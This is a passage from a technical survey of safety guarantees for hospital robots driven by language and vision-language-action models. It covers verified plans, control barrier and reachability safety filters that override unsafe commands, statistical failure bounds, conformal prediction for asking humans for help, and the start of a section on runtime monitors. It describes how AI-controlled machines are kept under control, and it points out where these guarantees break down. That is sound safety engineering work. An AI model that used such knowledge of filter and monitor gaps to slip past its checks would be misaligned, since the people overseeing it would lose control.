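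The rule lists averaged 17 to 46 rules, depending on the benchmark, so an engineer could read one in full. The decision trees had between 256 and 36,031 nodes. Small lists also made verification easier because they exclude many actions, which leaves the checker fewer states to explore. For Pac-Man games of 100 steps, PRISM couldn't build the full model, but it could check the 14.1-million-state version restricted by a rule list.

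The largest grids were 20 by 20, or 400 cells, and a hospital would soon exceed that. A ward of 40 by 20 metres, divided into 10-centimetre squares, has 80,000 cells. If a robot and one person could each be in any of them, there are 6.4 billion combinations of positions. A coarser map would greatly reduce that number, but it would also hide the difference between passing a patient at half a metre and at one metre.

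Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds. PRISM can also build a controller for a single map without a language model, but on the grids this took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. Writing a new rule list took even longer, a median of 808 seconds (over 13 minutes).

The method therefore saves time only if the robot reuses its lists. For the patterned maps, the robot recovered the time spent writing a new list after about nine maps of 10 by 10, or three of 14 by 14. In the tests, a robot with three stored lists could start about 85% of runs in hand-picked sequences of maps, and about 95% in random sequences, without writing a new list. For our robot, a wait of 2.7 seconds before a delivery would be fine, but in 13 minutes the meal would go cold.

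The thresholds are very low for a machine that works near people. A controller can pass with a 30% chance of hitting the obstacle on each of the three legs, so the requirements alone guarantee only a 10% chance of a run without collisions. A hospital would need far stricter thresholds, and possibly no controller could meet them when moves slip 30% of the time.

The guarantee also holds only for the model of the map. Arya and colleagues state that their framework assumes exact models. PRISM takes the slip probability, the position of every wall and the obstacle's route as given, and small errors in them can matter. Suppose a delivery takes ten moves and each succeeds with probability 0.98. The delivery succeeds with probability 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.8. If a freshly mopped floor lowers each move's probability to 0.97, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.74, but the certificate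 still shows 0.82. The software can check again when the map changes, if something detects the change. Here the map is the same, so the robot would have to notice that its wheels are slipping.

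## Provable limits on motion

Even with a verified plan, the VLA still generates the robot's movements. It turns the step "put the tray on the bedside table" into a stream of arm commands, perhaps 20 a second, and nobody can interpret how the network produces them. A safety filter between the network and the motors changes or blocks any command that would take the robot out of a safe set of states.

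The filter needs a model of how the robot moves, a measurement of where things are, and a definition of the states to avoid. With these it can calculate the effect of any command, whether from a VLA or a person with a joystick, so it doesn't need a model of the VLA or a prediction of what the VLA will propose. In principle, the proof would still hold if a hospital replaced the VLA.

### Stopping distance and reachable sets

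Suppose our robot is driving at 1 m/s when somebody steps into the corridor. In EvoPlan's office test, the system took a median of 0.22 seconds to send a new command after a person came close. If our robot reacts as quickly and then brakes at 1 m/s² (perhaps the hardest it can brake without spilling the soup it is carrying), it travels 0.22 m before braking and v²/2a = 0.5 m while braking. It stops after 1.22 seconds, having travelled 0.72 m. If a slippery floor might reduce the braking to 0.8 m/s², the robot could stop anywhere between 0.72 m and 0.85 m ahead.

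That interval is a simple reachable set. A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a given time, under every command and disturbance the model allows. The filter checks the whole set, so it doesn't have to predict which state will occur.

People also have reachable sets. With the better brakes, a person approaching at up to 0.5 m/s may be 0.61 m closer by the time the robot stops. To stop half a metre from the person, the robot has to react while they are at least 1.83 m away. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, that distance rises to 3.17 m. A proof would also have to use the longest possible reaction time instead of the median, which half of the cases exceed.

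A robot can therefore be in trouble before anything has gone wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, distinguish states that are already failures from states in which the robot is doomed to fail whatever it does. A method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the doomed states by solving

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

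Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, which is negative once a failure has occurred, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state s onward if it always chooses the best action. When V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter lets the proposed commands through while V is well above zero and switches to the best action when V gets close to zero.

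Exact solutions usually need a grid over all states, which brings back state explosion. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with 100 points for each has 10^28 states.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. An engineer writes down a function h that measures the margin to danger and is positive when the robot is safe. The filter then limits how fast h may shrink:

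dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·exp(−γt), which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, write the filter as a small optimisation problem that the software solves at every control step:

choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The robot executes the permitted command u closest to the VLA's proposal u_VLA. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

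Suppose a person is 2 m away, the required gap is 0.5 m, and γ is 1 per second. The margin h is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m. It shrinks at the robot's speed towards the person, v, plus the person's speed towards the robot, p. The condition becomes

v + p ≤ 1.5 m/s

If the person approaches at no more than 0.5 m/s, the robot may advance at up to 1.0 m/s. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.6 m/s unchanged and reduces 1.3 m/s to 1.0 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot must retreat at 0.1 m/s.

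The limit tightens as the robot and the person get closer. With the slower person, the robot has to stand still at 1 m, and at half a metre it has to retreat at 0.5 m/s, as fast as the person approaches. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot can reverse at that speed and has nothing behind it. When no command satisfies the condition, a filter usually stops the robot, which is not always safe.

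The calculation also assumes that the software can change the robot's speed instantly. At the start of the example, the margin shrinks at 1.5 m/s, so the speed limit falls by 1.5 m/s every second. A robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² could not slow down quickly enough to stay within the limit. Engineers can choose a smaller γ, so that the robot slows earlier, or include the robot's speed in h. They also have to allow for movement between commands. At 20 commands a second, two parties closing at 1.5 m/s get 7.5 cm nearer between commands.

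Even when the mathematics is correct, the proof holds only if people approach no faster than the filter assumes. Suppose the filter assumes a maximum of 0.5 m/s, and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Even if the filter measures the distance perfectly and the robot obeys it instantly, slowing and then reversing, the gap falls below half a metre after about 0.9 seconds. If the person keeps walking, the person and the robot touch after about 1.5 seconds.

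Assuming that everyone moves at 1.6 m/s fixes this for people who walk, but not for a nurse running to an emergency. It also makes the robot much less useful, because it would have to back away from anyone within 2.1 m, including a sleeping patient. The robot could assume a lower speed for people in bed, but then the proof would depend on a learned model correctly recognising who is in bed.

### Reachable sets from recorded driving

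The robot's own motion is easier to bound than a visitor's, but engineers' equations for it can still be wrong. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) used recorded data instead of relying on such equations. They first collected 600 steps of noisy driving data in an empty environment, recording the robot's position and heading, the command it received, and where it was one step later. Then they gave GPT-4o the robot's position, the goal and the laser scanner's distance readings as text, and had it write the next few speed and turning commands directly.

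For each planned command, the software finds the straight-line (linear) model that best fits the recordings around that command. It applies this model to the set of places where the robot might be now, then enlarges the result:

next set = fitted model (current set, command) + misfit + gaps + noise

The misfit term comes from the largest differences between the fitted model and the recordings. The gaps term covers situations between the recorded ones and depends on how sharply the robot's response can change from one situation to the next. The noise term is the largest disturbance the engineers allow for. Adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other, so the resulting set tends to grow with each step as uncertainty accumulates.

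If any of these sets touches an obstacle, the software gradually adjusts the commands until none does. If it can't do this within one time step, the robot continues with the last plan that passed this check. Every accepted plan ends with the robot stopped, so by induction the robot always has a safe option, whatever the language model outputs.

The theorem requires the noise to stay within known bounds. A bell curve has no largest value, so someone has to decide where to cut it off. The recordings must be extensive enough to show how sharply the robot's response can change, and the robot must still behave as it did when they were made, which a freshly mopped floor could prevent. Obstacles must also stay where they are during a run, and the robot must sense all of them instantly. The theorem therefore does not cover a ward full of walking people, though Hafez and colleagues point to other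 reachability methods that could handle moving obstacles.

They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house, and on a real JetRacer, a small model car, in a laboratory. They report no collisions for the TurtleBot3 with three or five obstacles and plans of three to ten steps, but don't say how many runs this covers. The check took from 0.04 seconds in the easiest of these cases to 0.22 seconds in the hardest. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for the new one, and still did not prevent some collisions.

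The JetRacer also avoided the obstacles and reached its goal, but a motion-capture system with ten cameras supplied its exact position, which a hospital robot would have to estimate from its own sensors. The use of GPT-4o, now an old model, matters less because the theorem doesn't refer to the language model. A better model would help the robot reach its goal more often without changing the guarantee.

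### Filters for vision-language-action models

An arm reaching among household objects is harder to filter than a car among boxes, because the filter has to find the obstacles in camera images without treating the object the arm is supposed to pick up as one of them.

Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to name the one object most likely to be in the way. A second network locates that object, depth cameras measure its surface, and the software encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. The margin h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter then works as described above. This last calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

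Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the vision-language model has assessed the scene correctly and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. They tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs of LIBERO tasks with extra obstacles. With the arm free to move and rotate, adding AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, but nearly a third still included a collision despite the proof.

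The theorem is correct, but some runs failed for reasons it does not cover. In some, the vision-language model named the wrong object or the second network misplaced it, and in others the ellipsoid was too small. To remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can also remove real parts of the object. The proof also covers only the hand, and sometimes another part of the arm hit something.

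Overall task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer hid the object it needed by knocking things over. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. A filter can itself cause distribution shift. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically.

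Identifying obstacles with a vision-language model is also slow, so filters of this kind tend to do it only once, before the arm starts to move. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the information from the VLA instead. They found that one small part of π0.5, a single "attention head", concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. Their filter, KNOWS, treats every other tracked object as an obstacle and updates the positions at every step. If the attention signal is unclear, it counts everything as an obstacle. The procedure takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

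The table averages their collision rates over four groups of tasks, in percent of runs:

| Filter | Still obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 76 |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 21 | 71 |
| KNOWS | 27 | 27 |

The second filter stands in for AEGIS, and the simulator gave it each obstacle's exact starting position. With this information, it beat KNOWS when the obstacles stayed still, but it barely helped when they moved, even though each moved for only a second and a half.

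KNOWS lacks the proof. Park and colleagues relaxed the condition that certifies the two ellipsoids as separate so that the filter could handle obstacles the robot doesn't control, and they describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate. The filter is also less independent of the VLA. If the VLA directs the robot to the patient's glass instead of the tray, KNOWS will normally treat the glass as the intended target and stop protecting it.

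### Hazards that are hard to measure

A rule about what objects mean can sometimes be expressed as a rule about distance, like a rule against collisions. The rule against setting a hot tray on a patient's lap, for example, could become a forbidden region above the lap, and a barrier function can keep the tray out of that region as it would keep it out of a wall. Park and colleagues mention a filter by Brunke and colleagues (2025) that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic constraints. The proof for such a filter can still hold for the regions it has, but no proof covers the choice of regions. If a language model omits the lap, or the camera software draws it in the wrong place, the filter will allow the robot to burn the patient.

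The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters with slow reasoning about meaning, and describes a lightweight semantic layer from the HazardArena framework as a compromise. The layer may well prevent accidents, but the survey recommends it for its efficiency rather than for any guarantee.

Other hazards, such as soup spilling from a tilted bowl, are hard to describe with an equation. Nakamura and colleagues worked on a similar problem, in which a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, on 1,300 recordings of the arm. The arm spilled the sweets in 150 of these, picked up the bag cleanly in another 150, and moved at random in the rest. A second network learned to recognise a spill. The software then used the world model's predictions to solve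 the equation for V approximately, so that the filter could step in before a spill became unavoidable.

In a related simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one sequence, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks would fall, but they were not down until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. With the real bag, it reduced spills by 63.6% for a policy that had learned a bad grip. The reported rates are consistent with a drop from 11 spills in 15 runs to 4. In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the sweets fell out.

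This kind of filter no longer comes with a proof of safety. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the two networks, and their solution is approximate. The spill counts are empirical evidence rather than a formal guarantee, in the terms Kim, Park and colleagues use for safety claims.

Gaps in the world model's training can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data for a simulated car, the filter wrongly classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses the more dangerous case, in which the world model hallucinates a good outcome in a situation its training didn't cover. It proposes filters that take the model's uncertainty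 into account. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user set the filter's constraint with an image while the robot is operating. A nurse could perhaps show the robot a picture of a spilled tray, but the filter would still rely on the world model to predict whether a movement would cause a spill.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, arguing that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a safety-critical system. It proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the approach-speed example, the world model is "people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s,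 and the robot moves as commanded", the specification is "h stays positive", and the verifier is the barrier argument.

They aim for much more than keeping robots half a metre from people. One of their examples is a household robot that cleans, tidies and fetches things, whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". They acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally and discuss several ways to build or learn specifications, each with problems.

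The usual objection is that a proof is about a model, and no model contains the whole physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues state a strong version themselves, that the world may be too complex to model adequately even in principle. Kim and colleagues' point about constraints fixed beforehand is a more practical version, and they add that models of motion are also often not accurate enough in unstructured surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about perception supports the same objection, since a proof that starts from a learned description of the room can't be more certain than that description.

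Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and that it can allow for its own errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At 20 steps a second, a five-minute delivery takes 6,000 steps. The bound is then about 94% if ε is one in 100,000, and about 99.4% if ε is one in a million. These figures are useful if somebody can justify ε, but the proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from observing how often real people and floors depart from the model.

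For human behaviour, they suggest that the model should list what a person might do, without predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every item on the list. The speed limit in the example works this way. The robot has to estimate only how fast anybody might walk, not whether the visitor will turn left. The drawback is extra caution, as with the robot that backs away from a sleeping patient.

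They also reply that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must operate in a world that somebody can model accurately enough. This is less persuasive for robots, because a VLA may have learned a great deal about how trays behave in a form that nobody can extract and verify.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing instead, since that also requires assuming that the ward will stay similar to the test conditions. A hospital can also check an explicit assumption, such as "nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s", by taking measurements and monitoring with sensors. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and there will still be assumptions that nobody thinks to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a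 perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because safety also depends on the facts of the particular case. In this case, those facts include the oxygen hose on the floor of room 7.

Both sides could cite the AEGIS results. Collisions still happened, because the theorem's premises sometimes failed and the theorem covers only the hand, not the rest of the arm. But the filter made collision-free runs about four times as common, a large gain for a world model containing two ellipsoids. Partial models are most convincing when their premises are few, physical and easy to check, as with a laser scanner, a measured braking distance and a cautious estimate of walking speed. The claim that "no harm comes to humans" has none of these qualities, and nobody has yet proved it for any robot that serves meals.

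## Statistical bounds on failure

A motion filter's proof depends on numbers that engineers can get only by observation, such as how often people walk faster than the filter assumes. Other parts of the robot, including the planner, usually have no proof. In both cases, engineers can run the robot many times, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

### How much 300 clean runs prove

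Suppose our robot makes n test deliveries without a failure. If each delivery fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could still be higher, but a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

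Supporting a claim that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 deliveries takes about 30,000 test runs without a failure. At five minutes each, those runs would take 2,500 hours, or 104 days of continuous testing. If one run fails, the total rises to about 47,000, with no further failures allowed. If the developer updates the model partway through, the count arguably has to start again, because the earlier runs tested the old model.

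The formula also assumes that the test runs are independent samples of the work the robot will do. Repeating one delivery 300 times in the same room doesn't satisfy this. Suppose the robot fails in every room with a glass door and nowhere else, and a tenth of the hospital's rooms have one. If the engineers pick one room at random and run all 300 tests there, there is a 90% chance that every run succeeds. The formula then gives a bound of 1%, although the robot would fail in 10% of the hospital's rooms.

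Those 300 runs are good evidence about one room in its condition that day, but they provide little more evidence about the whole hospital than a single run would. One run in each of 30 randomly chosen rooms would be far more informative. If 10% of the hospital's rooms have glass doors, the chance that none of the 30 has one is only 0.9^30, or about 4%.

### Adding simulated runs

Most robotics studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%.

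Their method, SureSim, adds simulated trials and uses the real ones to correct the simulator. The engineers run the robot in a small number of real scenes, simulate those same scenes, and then simulate many more. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired scenes

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In the 60 scenes that the engineers also set up in reality, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in the real world. The simulator overstates the success rate by 8 points in those scenes, so the estimated real-world success rate is 82%.

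Badithela and colleagues tested this on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One controller had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they scored it on the other objects, giving partial credit for partial success. Using 60 paired scenes and 700 extra simulated ones reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for its average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed for the same precision without simulation. For a version of π0, it needed over 20% fewer. But in a test where the real and simulated scores were almost uncorrelated, SureSim did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

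This is useful for comparing controllers, but it can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000, because the interval is still 16 points wide and describes an average score rather than the rate of serious accidents. More simulation would not help much, because the small number of real scenes limits the precision. Even if the real and simulated results agreed in all 60 pairs, by the 3/n rule they could still disagree in up to about 5% of scenes, which could include scenes with a hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as the oxygen hose in room 7.

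The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated scenes come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues took their extra objects from a separate digital library, because nobody has a large enough collection of real objects with matching digital models.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold for the next one, which can help a robot decide whether to rely on its planner at a particular moment. The robot's overall failure rate doesn't help with that decision.

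Suppose a person has marked the correct next step in 99 past cases. Engineers score each case as 1 minus the probability that the planner gave to the correct step, so a higher score means a worse prediction. If these cases and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, then the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. Its chance of being among the 90 lowest is therefore 90 in 100.

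The engineers therefore set the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 past scores. The new score is at or below it with a probability of at least 90%. For n past cases and an error rate α, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the general rule: use the k-th smallest score, with

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

If the threshold is 0.8, the planner will give the correct step a probability of at least 0.2 in at least 90% of new cases, so the robot keeps every option that reaches 0.2. For example, if a nurse says, "Put the tray on the table", the planner might give the bedside table 50%, the overbed table 40% and a desk by the window 10%. The robot keeps both tables as options and rules out the desk.

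This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works or how good it is. A poor planner often gives the correct step a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the robot keep more options, but the guarantee still holds. For an error rate of one in 10,000, however, the engineers need at least 9,999 past cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, and the robot has to keep every option.

The guarantee also applies to the average over all cases, not to each type of scene. Suppose that 90% of deliveries go to ordinary rooms, where the robot keeps the correct step 99% of the time, and 10% go to isolation rooms, where it does so only 9% of the time. The average is 90%, as guaranteed, even though the robot rarely keeps the correct step in isolation rooms. A hospital could calibrate separately for each type of room if it has recognised that the types differ and has enough past cases of each.

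The threshold also depends on which past cases happen to be collected. A hospital that happens to collect 99 easy ones will set the threshold too low and keep using it. The guarantee also covers only the kind of error that the scores measure. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, sets its threshold on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

### Robots that ask for help

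In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robot planning with language models, which they believed had not been done before. Their system, KnowNo, carries out the next step if only one option passes the threshold and asks a person to choose if several do.

In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo uses the model's probabilities for the five letters. Letters are easier to compare than full sentences because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length. If the person finds that none of the options KnowNo offers is correct, they stop the robot.

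Tasks with several steps violate the assumption of exchangeability, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues handle this by treating the whole task as one case and giving it its worst step's score. The error rate then applies to the whole task, so it doesn't accumulate across steps.

KnowNo was calibrated with 400 cases, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. To protect against an unlucky set of cases, it was calibrated for a higher rate than the one guaranteed, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing 85% requires calibrating for about 89%.

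The table shows the results on real robots, in percent. Some instructions in the kitchen tasks were unclear in ways that could be dangerous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal.

| Task | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75 | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | – | 41 | 38 | 0 |
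| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 85 | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen tasks | Never asks | – | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests. With a simpler rule based on the model's raw probabilities, the robot had to ask for help more often to reach the same success rate, in 72% of steps when sorting food and 81% in the kitchen. With a weaker planner, KnowNo should maintain its success rate by having the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model, PaLM-2L, with the weaker GPT-3.5, 87% of plans for the kitchen tasks were still correct, but the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

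The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of steps, not their execution. The guarantee assumes that the text describing the scene includes all the relevant objects, that the arm can carry out the steps, and that the person answers correctly. The last assumption may be hard to satisfy on a busy ward. KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, and a nurse who gets a question on almost every delivery might start answering without looking.

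To bound the failure rate of a whole delivery, the hospital would also need bounds for perception and movement. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate bounds for a care robot's plan, its surroundings and its motion. The sum of these bounds is a valid bound on the overall failure rate, even if the failures are related. If each of the three fails in at most 1% of deliveries, at least one fails in at most 3%. The paper lists two open problems in obtaining such bounds: a working robot's records are not independent samples, and its surroundings change over time.

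### Fewer questions

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, observe that ordinary training ignores the threshold that engineers apply afterwards. Their method recalculates the threshold during training. When the correct step passes the threshold, the method also penalises the model if the strongest wrong step passes.

The test used a small language model that gave one of six commands at a time, such as "turn left", in a simulated grid world. With ordinary training, the planner needed help on 12.7% of steps and completed 41.2% of missions without any help. With CoFineLLM, it needed help on 9.7% of steps and completed 49.8% of missions alone. Counting missions with help, both versions succeeded on 98.7%, above the 95% target. The improvement is modest, and a grid with six commands is much simpler than a hospital ward.

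The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists other extensions of this line of work. One distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks, which would help a robot decide what to ask. For example, a nurse can easily say which table she meant but may not know how the robot's arm should get around a drip stand. Another extension, from 2026, revises plans against explicit assumptions.

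### The penalty for change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. The total variation distance measures how far they may differ. It is the largest difference in any one event's probability between two situations. If 20% of deliveries happen during visiting hours on the old ward and 30% on the new one, the distance is at least 0.1.

A failure is also an event, so its probability can't rise by more than this distance:

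new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance

A failure rate of 1% can therefore rise to 11% at a distance of 0.1. For example, if a tenth of the deliveries were of a new kind that always failed, the rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. The rate could also stay the same or fall. Wang and colleagues tested their planner with the old threshold on 80 missions in a different grid with new objects, and it got 98.1% right, above the 95% target.

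Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof of this bound for conformal prediction in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, but they call estimating the distance from samples alone impractical. Even the exact distance would be of little use for camera images. If one ward has green walls and the other white, almost any picture reveals which ward it shows. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows a failure rate of 100%.

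Comparing the scores instead of the images gives a more useful bound. Barber and colleagues point out that a change in something the model ignores does not change its scores. If the planner does equally well with green and white walls, the distance between the scores from the two wards is zero. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) compares only the share of each ward's scores that falls below a threshold, and uses the largest difference across all thresholds. This difference is often much smaller than the total variation distance. But somebody has to mark the correct steps on the new ward before its scores can be calculated.

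A statistical guarantee can fail even if the robot's environment doesn't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that changing the settings used to run a language model can shift its scores even when the tasks stay the same.

Tests with VLAs suggest that statistical bounds can become much less reliable when tasks change. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a failure alarm to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On tasks included in the calibration, both limits held every time the procedure certified them. On tasks absent from the calibration, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the other methods tested.

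### Thresholds that allow for change

Statisticians have adapted conformal prediction to changing conditions in several ways. Each requires somebody to know something different about the change.

| Version | What somebody has to know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by a known shift | How much more or less common each kind of case has become | The target rate, on average over new cases |
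| Weighted by age | That recent cases resemble the next one | The target rate, minus a loss that grows with the drift |
| Distributionally robust | An upper limit on the size of the shift | The target rate for any shift within that limit |
| Adaptive | Whether each past prediction was right, soon afterwards | The target rate, on average over a long time |

**Weighted versions** count some past cases more than others. Suppose 10% of past cases come from visiting hours, but 40% of new deliveries will take place then. The engineers give each visiting-hours case a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 2/3, then calculate the threshold from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the change affects only how often each kind of case occurs, not which step is correct. If the hospital has no past cases from visiting hours, weighting cannot restore the guarantee.

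Those weights are easy to supply for visiting hours but hard to supply for a whole camera image. Correia and Louizos learn weights from cases on the new ward, without needing anyone to mark the correct steps. Their software scores every possible answer to each new case. The correct answer is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The resulting limits can be loose, and they tested the method on a small regression problem and image classification, not on robots.

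Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance, for example by making each case count 1% less than the one after it, so they don't have to estimate the shift. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But old cases soon count for very little. With a 1% reduction per case, even an endless record has a total weight of only 99, so the engineers can't guarantee an error rate below 1% without keeping every option. Age weights also don't help on the first day after a sudden change, when every past case is out of date.

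Distributionally robust versions set a threshold that works for every shift up to a chosen size. With total variation distance, engineers subtract the size of the shift from the target error rate, so to guarantee an error rate of 10% despite a shift of 0.04, they calibrate for 6%. If the target is 1% and the shift may be as large as 0.1, no calibration is strict enough, and the robot has to keep every option and ask each time.

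Assuming a limit on how far the scores can move is less demanding. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit for a vehicle that predicts where others are going. Suppose that 90% of past predictions were within 0.4 m of the true position, and that changed conditions can make each error at most 0.1 m larger. The true position will then still be within 0.5 m of the prediction at least 90% of the time, so the vehicle keeps clear of that area.

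To keep the extra margin small, they also train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for the current conditions, which the vehicle identifies from a measurement such as traffic density. They set the threshold from these artificial errors, so the margin has to cover only the difference between them and the real ones.

The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten altered environments. The generative model had trained on five of these environments. With the margin, the vehicle was almost always safe, and its predictions reached the 90% target in all ten. Without the margin, there were collisions, although replanning at every step prevented many others.

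The environments differed only in the obstacles' speeds and destinations, and the five new ones fell within the range used in training, so the test is encouraging but not hard. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few cases in the new environment or from similar ones.

**Adaptive versions** need no limit on the shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one in 2021 that corrects the threshold after every case:

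next working error rate = current working error rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the robot's options left out the correct step and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the corrections. Suppose the target is 10% and γ is 0.01. Each success raises the working error rate by 0.001, so the robot keeps slightly fewer options. Each miss lowers it by 0.009, so the robot keeps more. These changes balance only if there is one miss for every nine successes, so over the long run the robot misses 10% of cases, no matter how the ward changes.

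The software needs feedback soon afterwards on whether it was right. This is easy to get when it predicts where a visitor will be in one second, because the robot can look again. When a patient eats a meal they shouldn't have, the feedback may arrive hours later or never.

A long-run average also doesn't show when the mistakes happen. With a target of 1%, the robot may make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 deliveries. The average is the same whether they are spread over a year or all occur in the week after the robot moves to a new ward. Rahaman and colleagues criticize adaptive methods in motion planning for a similar reason, since a guarantee averaged over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment.

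This may be acceptable for mistakes a nurse can correct, such as leaving a tray on the wrong table, but it is not when the first miss gives a patient with a severe allergy the wrong meal, because the software becomes more cautious only after the harm. A stricter target also makes the feedback rarer. If the robot makes a fatal mistake on average once in 10,000 deliveries, the software has one death to learn from in that time.

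## Runtime monitors that detect failing behaviour

An adaptive threshold improves only after the robot has made a mistake. A runtime monitor should give a warning earlier, while the robot is still performing its task. Most of the recent monitors track the vision-language-action (VLA) model, because checking the plan does not cover the robot's movements.

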